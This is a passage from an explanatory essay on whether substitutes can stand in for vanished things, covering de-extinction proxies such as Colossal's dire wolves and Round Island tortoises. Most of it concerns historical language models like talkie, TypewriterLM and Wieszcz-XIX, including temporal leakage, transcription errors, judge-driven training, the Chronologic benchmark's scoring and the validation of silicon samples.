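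One point in Colossal's favour is that the principles count "reducing losses in other species" as a conservation benefit, and Colossal has cloned red wolves, which are critically endangered. But that work supports cloning from blood samples more than it supports giving grey wolves dire wolf traits.

The principles may not be the right test, because the IUCN wrote them for animals that people intend to release and notes that they do not apply directly to biological research. The project could therefore be worthwhile research without producing a proxy in the IUCN's sense. Colossal could meet its numerical targets even if the animals were nothing like dire wolves. It wants at least two conservation programmes to adopt its methods by 2027, at least five scientific publications to cite its dire wolf genome data within three years, and no escapes.

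### Functions that nobody listed

The main objection to judging substitutes by function is that researchers test only the functions they thought to list. An extinct tortoise also trampled seedlings, moved nutrients and competed with other animals, and it may have done things that nobody has guessed. The ecosystem has changed too, so a substitute that behaves as the extinct species did could still have the wrong effects. The ecologist Mark Davis told Scientific American that "there are no guarantees when trying to manipulate nature," and the article recalls the disastrous introduction of cane toads to Australia.

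Supporters can reply that a substitute does not have to do everything the original did. If ebony needs an animal to spread its seeds, a tortoise that does so is better than none, even if it differs from the extinct species in other ways. Conservationists can also watch for side effects and remove the animals if necessary. On Round Island, researchers checked whether tortoises were competing for food with Telfair's skink, a threatened lizard. The two species ate many of the same plants but tended to prefer different ones, so serious competition seems unlikely for now.

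This is a good defence of releasing the tortoises, and it supports the claim that they have restored a particular function, but not the broader claim that they have replaced the extinct species, because a list of restored functions cannot show that the unlisted ones are unimportant. The reply also works better for large, slow tortoises on a small islet than for animals that could spread quickly across a continent.

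Researchers also disagree about which effects count as harm. Trepel (2026), in *Reevaluating introduced herbivores in conservation*, criticises EICAT, the IUCN's scheme for classifying the environmental impacts of introduced species. Grazing and physical disturbance can stop a few plants from crowding out the rest, so Trepel argues that treating these effects as inherently harmful confuses ecology with value judgements. For example, the extra bare ground on Round Island could give rare native plants room to grow, but reducing soil erosion is one of the restoration project's main aims. Measuring the bare ground more precisely would not settle whether helping rare plants or reducing erosion should matter more.

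## What gets into a model of the past that should not be there?

Builders of historical language models use modern library catalogues, transcription software and often AI models to turn old documents into a chatbot, and each of these can bring in something from the present. When later knowledge enters a model that should know only an earlier period, this is called temporal leakage. Genome engineers face a similar problem when they fill gaps in an extinct animal's DNA from a living relative, which makes the new animal more like the relative.

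Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, contains information from after 1930, when its training text should have ended. When Levine and colleagues asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of his New Deal laws. It wrongly dated two 1933 laws to 1935, but nobody could have given this answer in 1930. The team attributes the answer to the finished model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. Whichever version gave it, the finished model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

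### Documents with the wrong date

Levine and colleagues collected books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States. Later text can still get in if a catalogue misdates a modern document, or if an editor later added an introduction or footnotes to an old book. The team built a filter that looks for word sequences that suggest later writing and removes suspicious documents. It judges whole documents, so a few modern footnotes in a long book might not trigger it.

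Wrong catalogue dates can let later text into a model's training data, and they are easy to miss. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The model could still state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team found a likely source for each leak in a long-running series that the catalogue listed under the year it began. One was a report on American mineral resources that started in 1882. The other was the journal of the House of Representatives, which started in 1789, so a volume from the late twentieth century could be listed as an eighteenth-century document.

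*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes the most detailed audit of this kind. Kocur assembled about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Among the documents from outside the Polish digital libraries, Kocur found 13 scans from collections that lend modern editions, none of which the catalogue's date field had flagged. Searching the text for later words and dates works better but produces false alarms. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, a 1908 loan had a repayment schedule running to 1968, and transcription software had turned the year 1289 in an encyclopaedia into 1989. Kocur therefore removed any document with one of the clearest signs, such as "gestapo", but removed documents with weaker clues only when those clues occurred together. This cleaning reduced the number of documents containing the word "hitler" from 331 to zero.

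Some later text still got through. One of the sources, a library of Polish literature, classifies works by when the original was written, so the collection included 79 translations recent enough to be in copyright and 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Together they make up 0.04% of the text. Counting everything by authors and translators who lived past 1918 gives an upper limit of 0.38% for later text from that library. A new translation of an old play brings in the language of the translator's time and the translator's understanding of the play, even if it mentions no later events.

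Even 0.04% can be a lot of text. If the same share of talkie's 260 billion tokens came from after 1930, that would be about 100 million tokens, or roughly a thousand novels, which is enough for the model to learn who won the Second World War.

### Errors from transcription

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so someone had to scan and transcribe all of talkie's training text from print. Levine and colleagues tested how much the transcription matters by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on text from conventional transcription software reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 evaluations. Simple automatic cleaning of the software's text raised this to about 70%.

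Newer transcription software uses AI models that are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that these models sometimes insert modern facts. This is probably because they fill in hard-to-read passages with whatever seems likely, which they learned mostly from modern text. People building a model of the past therefore have to choose between text with more transcription errors and text that may contain modern facts. The team is developing its own transcription system for old documents to avoid this.

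Transcription can also destroy text. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages by hand. In 11 of them, fewer than 1% of the characters were wrong, but the other nine were beyond repair because the software had mixed lines from neighbouring columns or cut sentences off in the middle. Kocur's cleaning pipeline then removed more text by dropping lines in which too few words consisted of letters. Those lines held about half of all the digits in the text, so the builders themselves biased the training data against the price lists and tables that newspaper readers of the time saw.

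Poor transcription makes it harder to say which of talkie's peculiarities come from its period. The team trained a "modern twin", with the same design and amount of training computation, on text from the web. Talkie did worse than the twin on average. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two were similar at basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that transcription errors and a different mix of subjects explain much of what remains. An error that both models make probably doesn't come from talkie's period. But the models differ in text quality and subject matter as well as period. A second twin, trained on modern text with similar transcription errors added, would help to separate the effects of these differences.

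### Looking for leaks in the finished model

One way to test for leakage is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to descriptions of events from different years. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially events from the 1950s and 1960s. This is good evidence that it contains much less information about the years after its cutoff, but an average can hide many individual leaks.

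Luo and colleagues also tested several historical models with direct questions about 1,744 events and used a modern model to mark the answers. The better-informed version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct detail for about 0.1% of the events after 1913 (roughly one in 1,168). This is weak evidence against leakage, because the rate was only about 6% for events before 1913, most of which its books presumably covered. If it recalls leaked events at that same 6% rate, its training text contains about 15 others for each one it recalls. The true number could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an earlier one.

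Wrong answers about later events can be more reassuring, because a model is unlikely to make basic mistakes about an event it has read much about. Kocur trained three small models on the Polish text, and the largest dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently treating it as a union between dynasties.

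All these tests look for later events, so they would miss a modern account of an old event, such as a recent history of the French Revolution. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may also have entered their model and are hard to detect, because someone has to draw out particular answers and judge them.

### Modern judges and period manners

After fine-tuning talkie on etiquette manuals and similar books, the team used modern AI to make it a better conversationalist. Talkie answered a range of invented requests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and training then made the preferred answers more likely. The judge's average rating on requests kept out of training rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team trained talkie on selected conversations between it and a larger Claude model.

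Levine and colleagues admit that AI feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this stage, an earlier version answered in listicles, the numbered lists common on modern websites. The date filters could not have prevented this, because the AI judge changed how talkie answered without adding any later documents.

A slight preference can have a large effect. The method that the team used is a form of direct preference optimisation. In its standard version, if the judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* in a share *p* of comparisons, complete training would change the odds between them as follows:

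$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*π₀* is the probability that the model gave an answer before this stage, *π* is the probability afterwards, and *β* controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose a model answers with a list 10% of the time and in paragraphs 90% of the time, and the judge prefers the list in 60% of comparisons. With *β* = 0.1, a common choice, the trained model would give lists about 86% of the time. In practice, training usually stops before it gets that far. The same arithmetic would apply to opinions if the judge preferred some to others.

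The choice of judge also matters. Kocur asked five modern models which of 301 passages written by a historical model expressed prejudice against a national, ethnic or religious group, and the highest share flagged by any judge was 6.3 times the lowest. Kocur used the judges only to mark passages, but if one had guided training, the historical model's manner would have depended on which judge Kocur chose.

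The talkie team hopes eventually to use its own historical models as judges. In April 2026 it was training a larger model, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. In mid-September Levine and colleagues still described the release as planned on their website.

### Answers in period wording only

TypewriterLM's builders tried to keep anything modern out of its answers. Each training answer comes from a passage published before 1914 and may contain only words and numbers from that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program discards any answer that breaks this rule, with some allowance for word endings and transcription errors. The builders trained one version on 1,000 such answers and 30 longer dialogues, half of them from parliamentary debates, and another on nearly 288,000 answers.

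This largely prevents modern words and facts from entering through the answers, apart from any that had already leaked into the passages. Modern AI was still part of the process, though. Claude wrote the questions for the smaller set, and people checked them. For the larger set, the historical model learned to write the questions, but a modern AI judge decided which question-answer pairs to keep.

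Old words can also carry a new meaning. Kocur's largest model assigned low surprisal to the Polish phrase for "Second World War", because each word in it was ordinary in 1900, but very high surprisal to the initials of Stalin's secret police. A vocabulary check would also miss phrases like the first. It would probably miss modern formatting too, such as a bulleted list, if the words were old enough.

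The drawbacks of the rule on wording are harder to measure. Both versions recall fewer historical facts than talkie, and the one with the smaller training set also follows instructions significantly worse. The other comes close to talkie at following instructions. But talkie is nearly twice as large and was trained on almost five times as much text, so the rule may not explain these differences.

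The rule may also make the imitation less faithful. About 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, so the model learns to answer questions mostly in the words of books. Those words are from the right period, but a person who was asked the same question over dinner in 1913 would probably have answered quite differently.

### Modern models as readers of old text

It would be much cheaper to give a modern model old documents and ask it to write or judge as people did then. Kocur tested this on Polish spelling. Before 1918, printers used both the endings *-cya* and *-cja*, but later they used only *-cja*. When told to continue a 1905 newspaper in the spelling of the day, two modern models used *-cja* at least 97% of the time. Four sample passages in the old spelling reduced this to 45% for one model and 77% for the other. Without samples, Kocur's largest model used *-cja*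 27% of the time, close to the 33% in real text of the period. With samples, this fell to 3%. Both modern models are small and were not trained to follow instructions, so a current chatbot would probably do better.

Judging old text is a different task, and errors in it can be harder to notice. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, gave six modern models 702 quotations about the weather, mostly German, from between 1500 and 2000. The models rated the month's temperature on a scale that climate historians use, from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm). Experts had already assigned each month an index, so the researchers could subtract it from a model's rating to see how much too warm or too cold the rating was.

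| Model | 1500s | 1700s | 1800–49 | 1900–49 | 1950–2000 | Drift per century | Drift with dates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.33 | −0.27 | +0.46 | +1.01 | +0.81 | +0.34 | +0.35 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.53 | −0.33 | +0.30 | +0.59 | +0.21 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Kimi-K2.6-Fast | −0.55 | −0.11 | +0.38 | +0.66 | +0.29 | +0.26 | not tested |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | −0.48 | −0.38 | +0.35 | +0.59 | +0.11 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
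| Qwen3.7-Plus | −0.30 | −0.02 | +0.38 | +0.64 | +0.28 | +0.20 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.68 | −0.48 | −0.02 | +0.20 | −0.52 | +0.13 | +0.12 |

All six models rated quotations from later years as warmer, relative to the experts' index. Claude's ratings were too cold on average but drifted in the same direction. The quotations from before 1900 covered equal numbers of cold, average and warm months in each period, so a changing mix of months cannot explain the drift before that date. The later quotations were not balanced in this way.

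Creanga and Dinu removed four-digit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" from the text and retested four models, but the drift hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the models apply a present-day assumption regardless of the date in the text. That explanation is incomplete, because such an assumption would make every century too warm by about the same amount. Either the models could still recognise the period from clues such as spelling, or the texts had changed in a way that misled them. The largest rise in every model came between the 1700s and the early 1800s, well before most modern warming, so it might reflect a change in how people wrote about the weather. Creanga and Dinu acknowledge that words for frost or mild winters may have changed their meaning, and suggest giving the same task to human readers.

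An ordinary evaluation would probably have missed the drift. On quotations from the twentieth century, Gemini's ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with the experts' index, the same as a simple statistical method that counts words. But Gemini's average error was 1.72 points, compared with 0.90 for the word counter. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so adding a constant to one of them doesn't change it. If the true values are −1, 0 and +1 and a model gives +1, +2 and +3, the correlation is perfect, although every answer is two points too warm. A test confined to one century also can't show how errors differ between centuries. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, because the word counter was trained on about 4,000 rated quotations and Gemini was given none. With three similar examples in its instructions, Gemini's correlation rose to 0.41 and its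 error fell to 1.44. Training on old text didn't guarantee success either. A model trained from scratch on historical German had a correlation of about zero.

Calendar year accounts for only about 1% to 5% of the variation in the models' errors, so for a single quotation the drift matters far less than other mistakes. But a climate historian would average many quotations, which reduces random errors but not the drift. If individual ratings scatter by about two points, the random error in an average of 1,000 of them is only about 0.06 points. Over four centuries, the drift adds up to about half a point for Claude and 1.4 points for Gemini, on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers could detect the drift because experts had already rated the same months. For most questions about what people in the past thought or felt, nobody has compiled such ratings.

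## How can answers about the past be marked when no one alive can judge?

No expert ratings exist for how an American fashion writer of the 1870s would have described a sleeve, and none of those writers is alive to check a model's attempt. Researchers have instead tried to mark such attempts by comparing them with what people wrote at the time.

### Comparing answers works better than rating them

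In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. To mark the continuations, they trained a small model to estimate when a passage was written. Its estimates for GPT-4o's continuations clustered in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o 20 sample passages instead of one did not help. A language model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 did far better on this measure, although its prose was less coherent.

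Fine-tuning worked better than prompting. After training on about 2,000 period passages, a smaller version of GPT-4o produced text that an automated judge gave almost the same dates as real books. But the judge was trained only to estimate dates, so it could miss a modern idea in old-fashioned prose.

The team therefore turned to human experts and chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was about beriberi, which doctors of the time often blamed on a fungus instead of a poor diet. Another described sunrise on the moon in rich colours, because nobody in 1913 had seen a photograph of a world without air. The team fine-tuned the model again on questions based on these passages, then tested it on questions they had held back.

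Three experts first judged answers one at a time, deciding whether each was plausible for 1914, but this went badly. They agreed 79% of the time, but two people who each called two thirds of the answers plausible at random would agree 56% of the time. The experts often had to look things up and found it hard to decide how prejudiced a writer of 1914 should sound. They accepted 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers, but nobody had measured how many real passages they would accept, so it is hard to say whether 80% is good.

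A new group of experts then saw four unlabelled answers to each question and tried to pick the real one. They chose the real passage 83 times out of 149 (56%) and the fine-tuned model's answer 45 times (30%). If the two had been equally convincing, readers would have chosen them about equally often. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation might require a model trained on period text from the start. Newer models have weakened that conclusion, but the finding that people judge better when they compare answers shaped the next test.

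### Questions with answers from the period

The same three researchers and four colleagues released *Chronologic* in September 2026. It contains 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The team avoided famous authors, whose words a model might have memorised, and looked for texts with less common perspectives, such as the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in Bombay and Peking.

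| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap | 359 | Supply a missing clause in a 1910 book about Argentina |
| Writing a passage | 273 | Explain what happens to the soul after death, as a theosophical magazine might have in 1903 |
| Knowledge and inference | 234 | Give the title Philip V held before he became king of Spain, as an 1897 encyclopaedia would |

For 62 of the knowledge questions, the right answer is that nobody at the time could have known. One asks what a 1924 radio textbook would give as the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s.

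Every question specifies who is supposed to be answering. One, for example, is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have seen it in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had taken the lead. As a wrong answer, the team used a British government report of 1882 that credited Macaulay. The report is authentic period prose, so a judge that looked only at style might accept it, but it gives the view Basu was arguing against.

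### How the scoring works

The team scored models in two ways. In likelihood scoring, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to the real answer and compare it with the probabilities it assigns to three to seven wrong ones. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which rules out most commercial models. In free generation, the model instead writes its own answer and an AI judge marks it.

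For 520 of the simpler questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's answer with the real one, with neither labelled. The model's answer passes if Claude rates it at least as good. On pairs where the team already knew the correct verdict, Claude passed 2.7% of wrong answers and rejected about 4.2% of right ones.

The other 346 questions, including all those that ask for a passage, need finer marks. For these the team used the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of many two-way contests into a strength for each contestant, much as chess ratings do. If answers *i* and *j* have strengths *sᵢ* and *sⱼ*, the chance that the judge prefers *i* is:

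$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

Two equally strong answers each win half the time. An answer that is one unit stronger wins 73% of the time, and one that is three units stronger wins 95%.

One question is whether rifled guns would replace large smooth-bore ones. It is based on an American army engineer's 1861 book on coastal defence. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, first compared every pair of six reference answers in both orders, which gave the strengths below. It then compared an answer by GPT-4o with each reference answer. The GPT-4o answer's strength was −1.65, and the formula gives the last column.

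| Reference answer | Strength | Chance that GPT-4o's answer beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger real passage | +4.33 | 0.3% |
| Weaker real passage | +1.40 | 5% |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 5 | +1.34 | 5% |
| Imitation by Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 | 49% |
| Passage from an 1873 text | −2.33 | 66% |
| Passage from an 1864 text | −3.12 | 81% |

GPT-4o's answer beat the two weakest references and lost to both imitations. The judge gave no reasons, but the answer ended by expecting the two kinds of gun to coexist "until rifled technology matures further", and nobody in 1861 could be so sure that it would.

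References of middling quality are useful because they separate answers that would all lose to a real passage. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models using each in turn as the only reference. When used as the reference, the strongest model beat every rival on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts could not be used to tell which rival was better.

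The last step turns strength into a mark between 0 and 1. The researchers subtract the average strength of the real answers from the candidate's, which gives about −4.5 for GPT-4o, and read the mark off a curve. To set how steeply the curve falls, they took questions with more than one real answer, hid one of those answers and scored it as if a model had written it. If real answers vary widely in strength, a model's answer can be some way below their average and still be acceptable.

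The height of the curve, by contrast, was chosen by the team so that an answer as strong as the average real one gets 0.90, which makes the marks easier to compare with the rest of the test. If the height had been set from the data, that answer would have got between 0.33 and 0.65. A model's score of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of its answers could pass as real.

GPT-4o's answer got 0.159. Together with the 0.90, this is enough to reconstruct the curve roughly, with Δ as the difference in strength:

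$$\text{mark} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.2+0.86\,\Delta)}}$$

On this curve the stronger real passage would get about 0.97 and the weaker one about 0.72, barely above the 0.71 for Claude Opus 5's imitation. Both passages came from the same book, so even one author's real answers can get considerably different scores.

### What the models scored

The table gives free-generation scores out of 100. The date column shows how each answer compares with real passages of similar age and length. A score near 100 means a dating program treats the model's answers much like the real passages.

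| Model | Filling gaps | Writing passages | Knowledge | Matching the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
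| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| Talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |

The best models have nearly mastered gaps and facts, but writing a passage is harder. GPT-5.6 has the top score there, 71.7, and GPT-6-Astra's 71.4 is effectively the same, since only differences of about 11 points or more are statistically significant. Scores have risen quickly, from 26.0 for GPT-4o in summer 2024 to 71.7 two years later. Talkie scored only 32.9, despite its period training.

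To check whether the descriptions of context mattered, the team gave GPT-5.4 the same questions with the descriptions shuffled. Its score for writing passages fell by about 14 points, and its other scores fell by 6 or 7. This is good evidence that the model uses the descriptions and that the judge gives lower scores to answers that don't fit. But GPT-5.4 still scored 54.3 for passages written from the wrong point of view, higher than GPT-4.1 scored with the right one. Much of the score must therefore depend on whether the writing is relevant and competent, regardless of its point of view. Some of the shuffled descriptions may also have been close to the correct ones, which would make the drop look smaller.

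In likelihood scoring, talkie does best. The figures below show how often each model, including talkie's web-trained twin, gave the real answer a higher probability than any wrong answer.

| Model | Filling gaps (%) | Writing passages (%) | Knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
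| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |

Talkie leads only among the seven open models the team could test this way, and its scores are still low. Each question has one real answer and three to seven wrong ones, so guessing would be right 12.5% to 25% of the time, and talkie's 24.9% on passages may be little better than chance. The team says no model yet scores well enough to be a reliable basis for research.

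Some of talkie's lead could also come from answers in its training text. The team checked four other models for memorised passages and found none in 240 attempts, but did not check talkie. Its builders collected books from the same period, so they may have included some of the 187 sources.

### Why the two scores disagree

Part of the reason is that talkie is bad at following instructions. Its chat version picked the real text for a gap 37% of the time, but wrote an acceptable one only 6% of the time. Familiarity with old prose also helps in likelihood scoring. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite a test of everyday common sense, covering subjects such as cooking and fishing, in the style of the 1800s. The modern model Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66% to 54%, while that of their own model, TypewriterLM, rose from 36% to 40%. Modern models can therefore lose marks on old text even when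 the task needs no historical knowledge. The rewritten questions were a modern model's imitation of old prose, so real period text might have had a larger effect.

A more basic reason to prefer likelihood scoring is that it gets closer to the reference distribution. It depends on the probabilities a model gives to things people really wrote, while free generation only requires the model to find one acceptable answer. Suppose magazine writers of the 1880s were divided over whether women should ride bicycles. A model that opposed it every time could get full marks in free generation, since many real writers opposed it too, but it would badly misrepresent the debate. It would do poorly in likelihood scoring whenever the real answer was in favour.

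Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed that this kind of disagreement can occur in either direction. Their argument was about images but also applies to text. A program that stores real passages and reprints them at random will produce perfect prose, yet it gives almost no probability to any passage it has not stored. Conversely, a program could use an excellent model for 1% of its answers and produce gibberish the rest of the time. Its probability for any real passage would be at least a hundredth of the excellent model's, so its penalty for the whole passage would be higher by at most the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that is less than 0.05 per token, so the program would score almost as well as the excellent model.

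Modern models often give too narrow a range of answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended questions and found that they repeated themselves and gave answers similar to one another's, sometimes word for word. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study of creativity tasks in which models' answers were much more alike than people's.

The range can also be too wide. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) compared 258 prize-winning or shortlisted novels from 2001 to 2021 with chapters written by GPT-5. Software turned each text into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. The human novels had an average similarity of 0.635. When GPT-5 received only a one-line request, its chapters were more alike, at 0.682. When it also received detailed instructions and a short biography of an invented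 author, they were less alike than the novels, at 0.580. These more varied chapters had an average similarity of only 0.541 to the human novels, so a model's writing can vary widely without varying in the same ways as people's.

The comparison may exaggerate how alike the human novels are. The software averaged its measurements over each whole human novel, which smooths out whatever is unusual in any one part, but it measured only a single chapter from GPT-5.

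Which score matters more depends on the purpose. A teacher who wants a chatbot for a history lesson may need only one believable answer at a time. *Chronologic* also describes a possible experiment that takes advice from a 1910 conduct book and measures how its probability changes with the date, country or kind of writing. That experiment would need accurate probabilities.

### Does hindsight help more than ignorance?

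The success of the newest models led the team to suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reason about how the past differed from the present, not from models with no information about the present. This goes against the 2025 conclusion. The team cites the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who thought that understanding the past means bringing its world together with one's own rather than escaping from the present.

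The main evidence is that models can recognise faults in their own work. The team took answers that had scored below 0.5 and showed each one, alongside the real answer, to the model that wrote it. The reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) chose the real answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 was given four passages about sleeves, two from an 1871 ladies' magazine and two imitations, and identified both imitations. It rejected one partly because the passage named no fabrics, and a real fashion writer could hardly have avoided naming one.

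This is promising, but a model that knows little about the period could still choose the real answer by recognising machine-written prose. The obvious next step is to have models revise their answers and see whether their scores rise. Hindsight also seems to cause some of their mistakes. The team found that the best models exaggerate whatever now seems strange about the past. Their nineteenth-century characters say "thee" and "thou" where real people would not, and their women can be absurdly pious.

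Hindsight is a more serious problem when the answer depends on not knowing what happened next. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, some about events before the models' training data ended and others about later events. The models did better on the earlier events. Telling them to use only what was known before 2023 closed 48% of the gap.

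A comparison between two models suggests that the earlier questions were not simply easier. On questions about late 2024, a model whose training data covered that period had an average error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for a model whose data ended in September. The two did about equally well on questions whose outcomes were in neither model's training data.

The remaining gap was larger for reasoning models than for others, even though nearly 99% of their written explanations contained no later information. A historian could therefore find no anachronisms in a model's explanation even when hindsight had shaped its answer. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) also reports that such instructions have potential and limits.

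Some historical questions are very close to forecasting, which is a different task from writing period prose. To say what Londoners in January 1914 expected of the coming year, a model has to set aside the war, but knowing about the war does little harm to a description of the sleeves they wore. The case for training only on period text is still strong for questions about expectations. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) found that models trained from scratch on period text kept periods more distinct than fine-tuned modern models did. Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B for the same reason, though no model of this kind yet writes as well as the best commercial ones.

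### How much the marks can be trusted

The team asked six people to compare 90 pairs of answers, with two people judging each pair. The two agreed 66.7% of the time, and people agreed with the automated scoring 68.9% of the time. The team deliberately included many close pairs, so these figures probably understate agreement on typical answers. The AI judge therefore seems about as good as another reader, but the readers are modern too, and both could have the same mistaken ideas about the 1870s. Showing the judge real answers helps guard against this.

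The team estimates that each 10-point difference between two models' scores for writing passages adds about 5 percentage points to the chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer. If that holds over the 39 points between GPT-5.6 and talkie, a reader would prefer talkie's answer about three times in ten.

The judges are Claude models, so the team did not score any of Anthropic's models, in case the judges favoured them. The same bias could affect the reference answers. A Claude model judged Claude Opus 5's answer about coastal guns almost as strong as a real passage, although human editors had also marked it as partly valid. Also, when every real answer beats every wrong one, the contests show that the real answers are stronger but not by how much, because a wider gap would always fit the results at least as well. The size of the gap then depends mostly on an assumption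 built into the scoring.

Automated measures of style are still easy to fool. The team trained a program to tell human prose from machine prose, and GPT-4.1 scored 11.9 out of 100 on it. Fine-tuning the model on 340 examples raised its style score to 88.4, but its score for filling gaps fell from 65.6 to 38.9. The team advises against giving the style score much weight.

Nobody has measured how well people do on the test. A low human score would not excuse a model's mistakes, because people don't normally write as a theosophist of 1903. But a good score from historians would at least show that someone with hindsight can do it.

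The sources were mostly written by people who could get published, and about two thirds of the questions cover the years after 1880. The team says that testing a model of people chosen at random from the streets of 1850 would require a different benchmark, which would be very hard to build. A high score on the existing benchmark therefore does not support the validity ladder's population-level claims.

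Wilkens argues that comparison with surviving records is still unavoidable, because nobody alive can describe from experience what life was like before about 1930. Experts are therefore most useful for choosing test records that cover as many kinds of people as possible. Wilkens also warns that errors in a simulation carry over into any experiment based on it. If a model cannot reproduce the fiction of the 1920s, removing James Joyce from its training text and seeing what changes would reveal little about his influence.

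## Can a method tested on living people be trusted on absent ones?

Researchers can test how well a model imitates living people by comparing its answers with theirs. If the imitation is good, they may want to use the same method for people nobody can question. Most of the evidence comes from silicon samples, which are sets of answers that a language model generates in place of human respondents. To make one, a researcher describes a person to the model (a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, say), asks it to answer a survey as that person, and repeats this with many other descriptions. Some researchers instead give the model a real person's interview transcript or earlier survey answers.

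*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and notes proposals to extend it to elites, small minorities and people of the past. It distinguishes three approaches. The last column of the table applies each one to a vanished population.

| Approach | What researchers do | What the conclusion rests on | For the people of 1875 |
|---|---|---|---|
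| Validate, then simulate | Show that a model matches people on some questions, then use it alone on others | The model's accuracy carrying over to the new questions | Possible, but nobody can check the result |
| Simulate, then validate | Use a model to find promising hypotheses, then test those on people | The new human answers | Possible only if an archive can supply the test |
| Statistical calibration | Put the same questions to people and the model, measure the model's error and correct for it | A suitable sample of human answers | Impossible without respondents |

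Hullman and colleagues argue that validating a model first cannot rule out systematic errors, and so is unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis. Such validation requires, among other things, that the model was not trained on the test material. A model trained on a published experiment may reproduce its result without being able to predict the result of a new one, and researchers rarely check for this.

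It also requires the model's errors to be unrelated to what the researcher is studying. Suppose a model's figures are 3 points too high for townspeople and 3 points too low for farmers, and the groups are the same size. The overall average will be right, but if townspeople really score 4 points higher than farmers, the model will show a gap of 10. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet an estimate based on those labels was off by about 30%. To show that a model had no such errors, researchers would probably need to have the human answers already.

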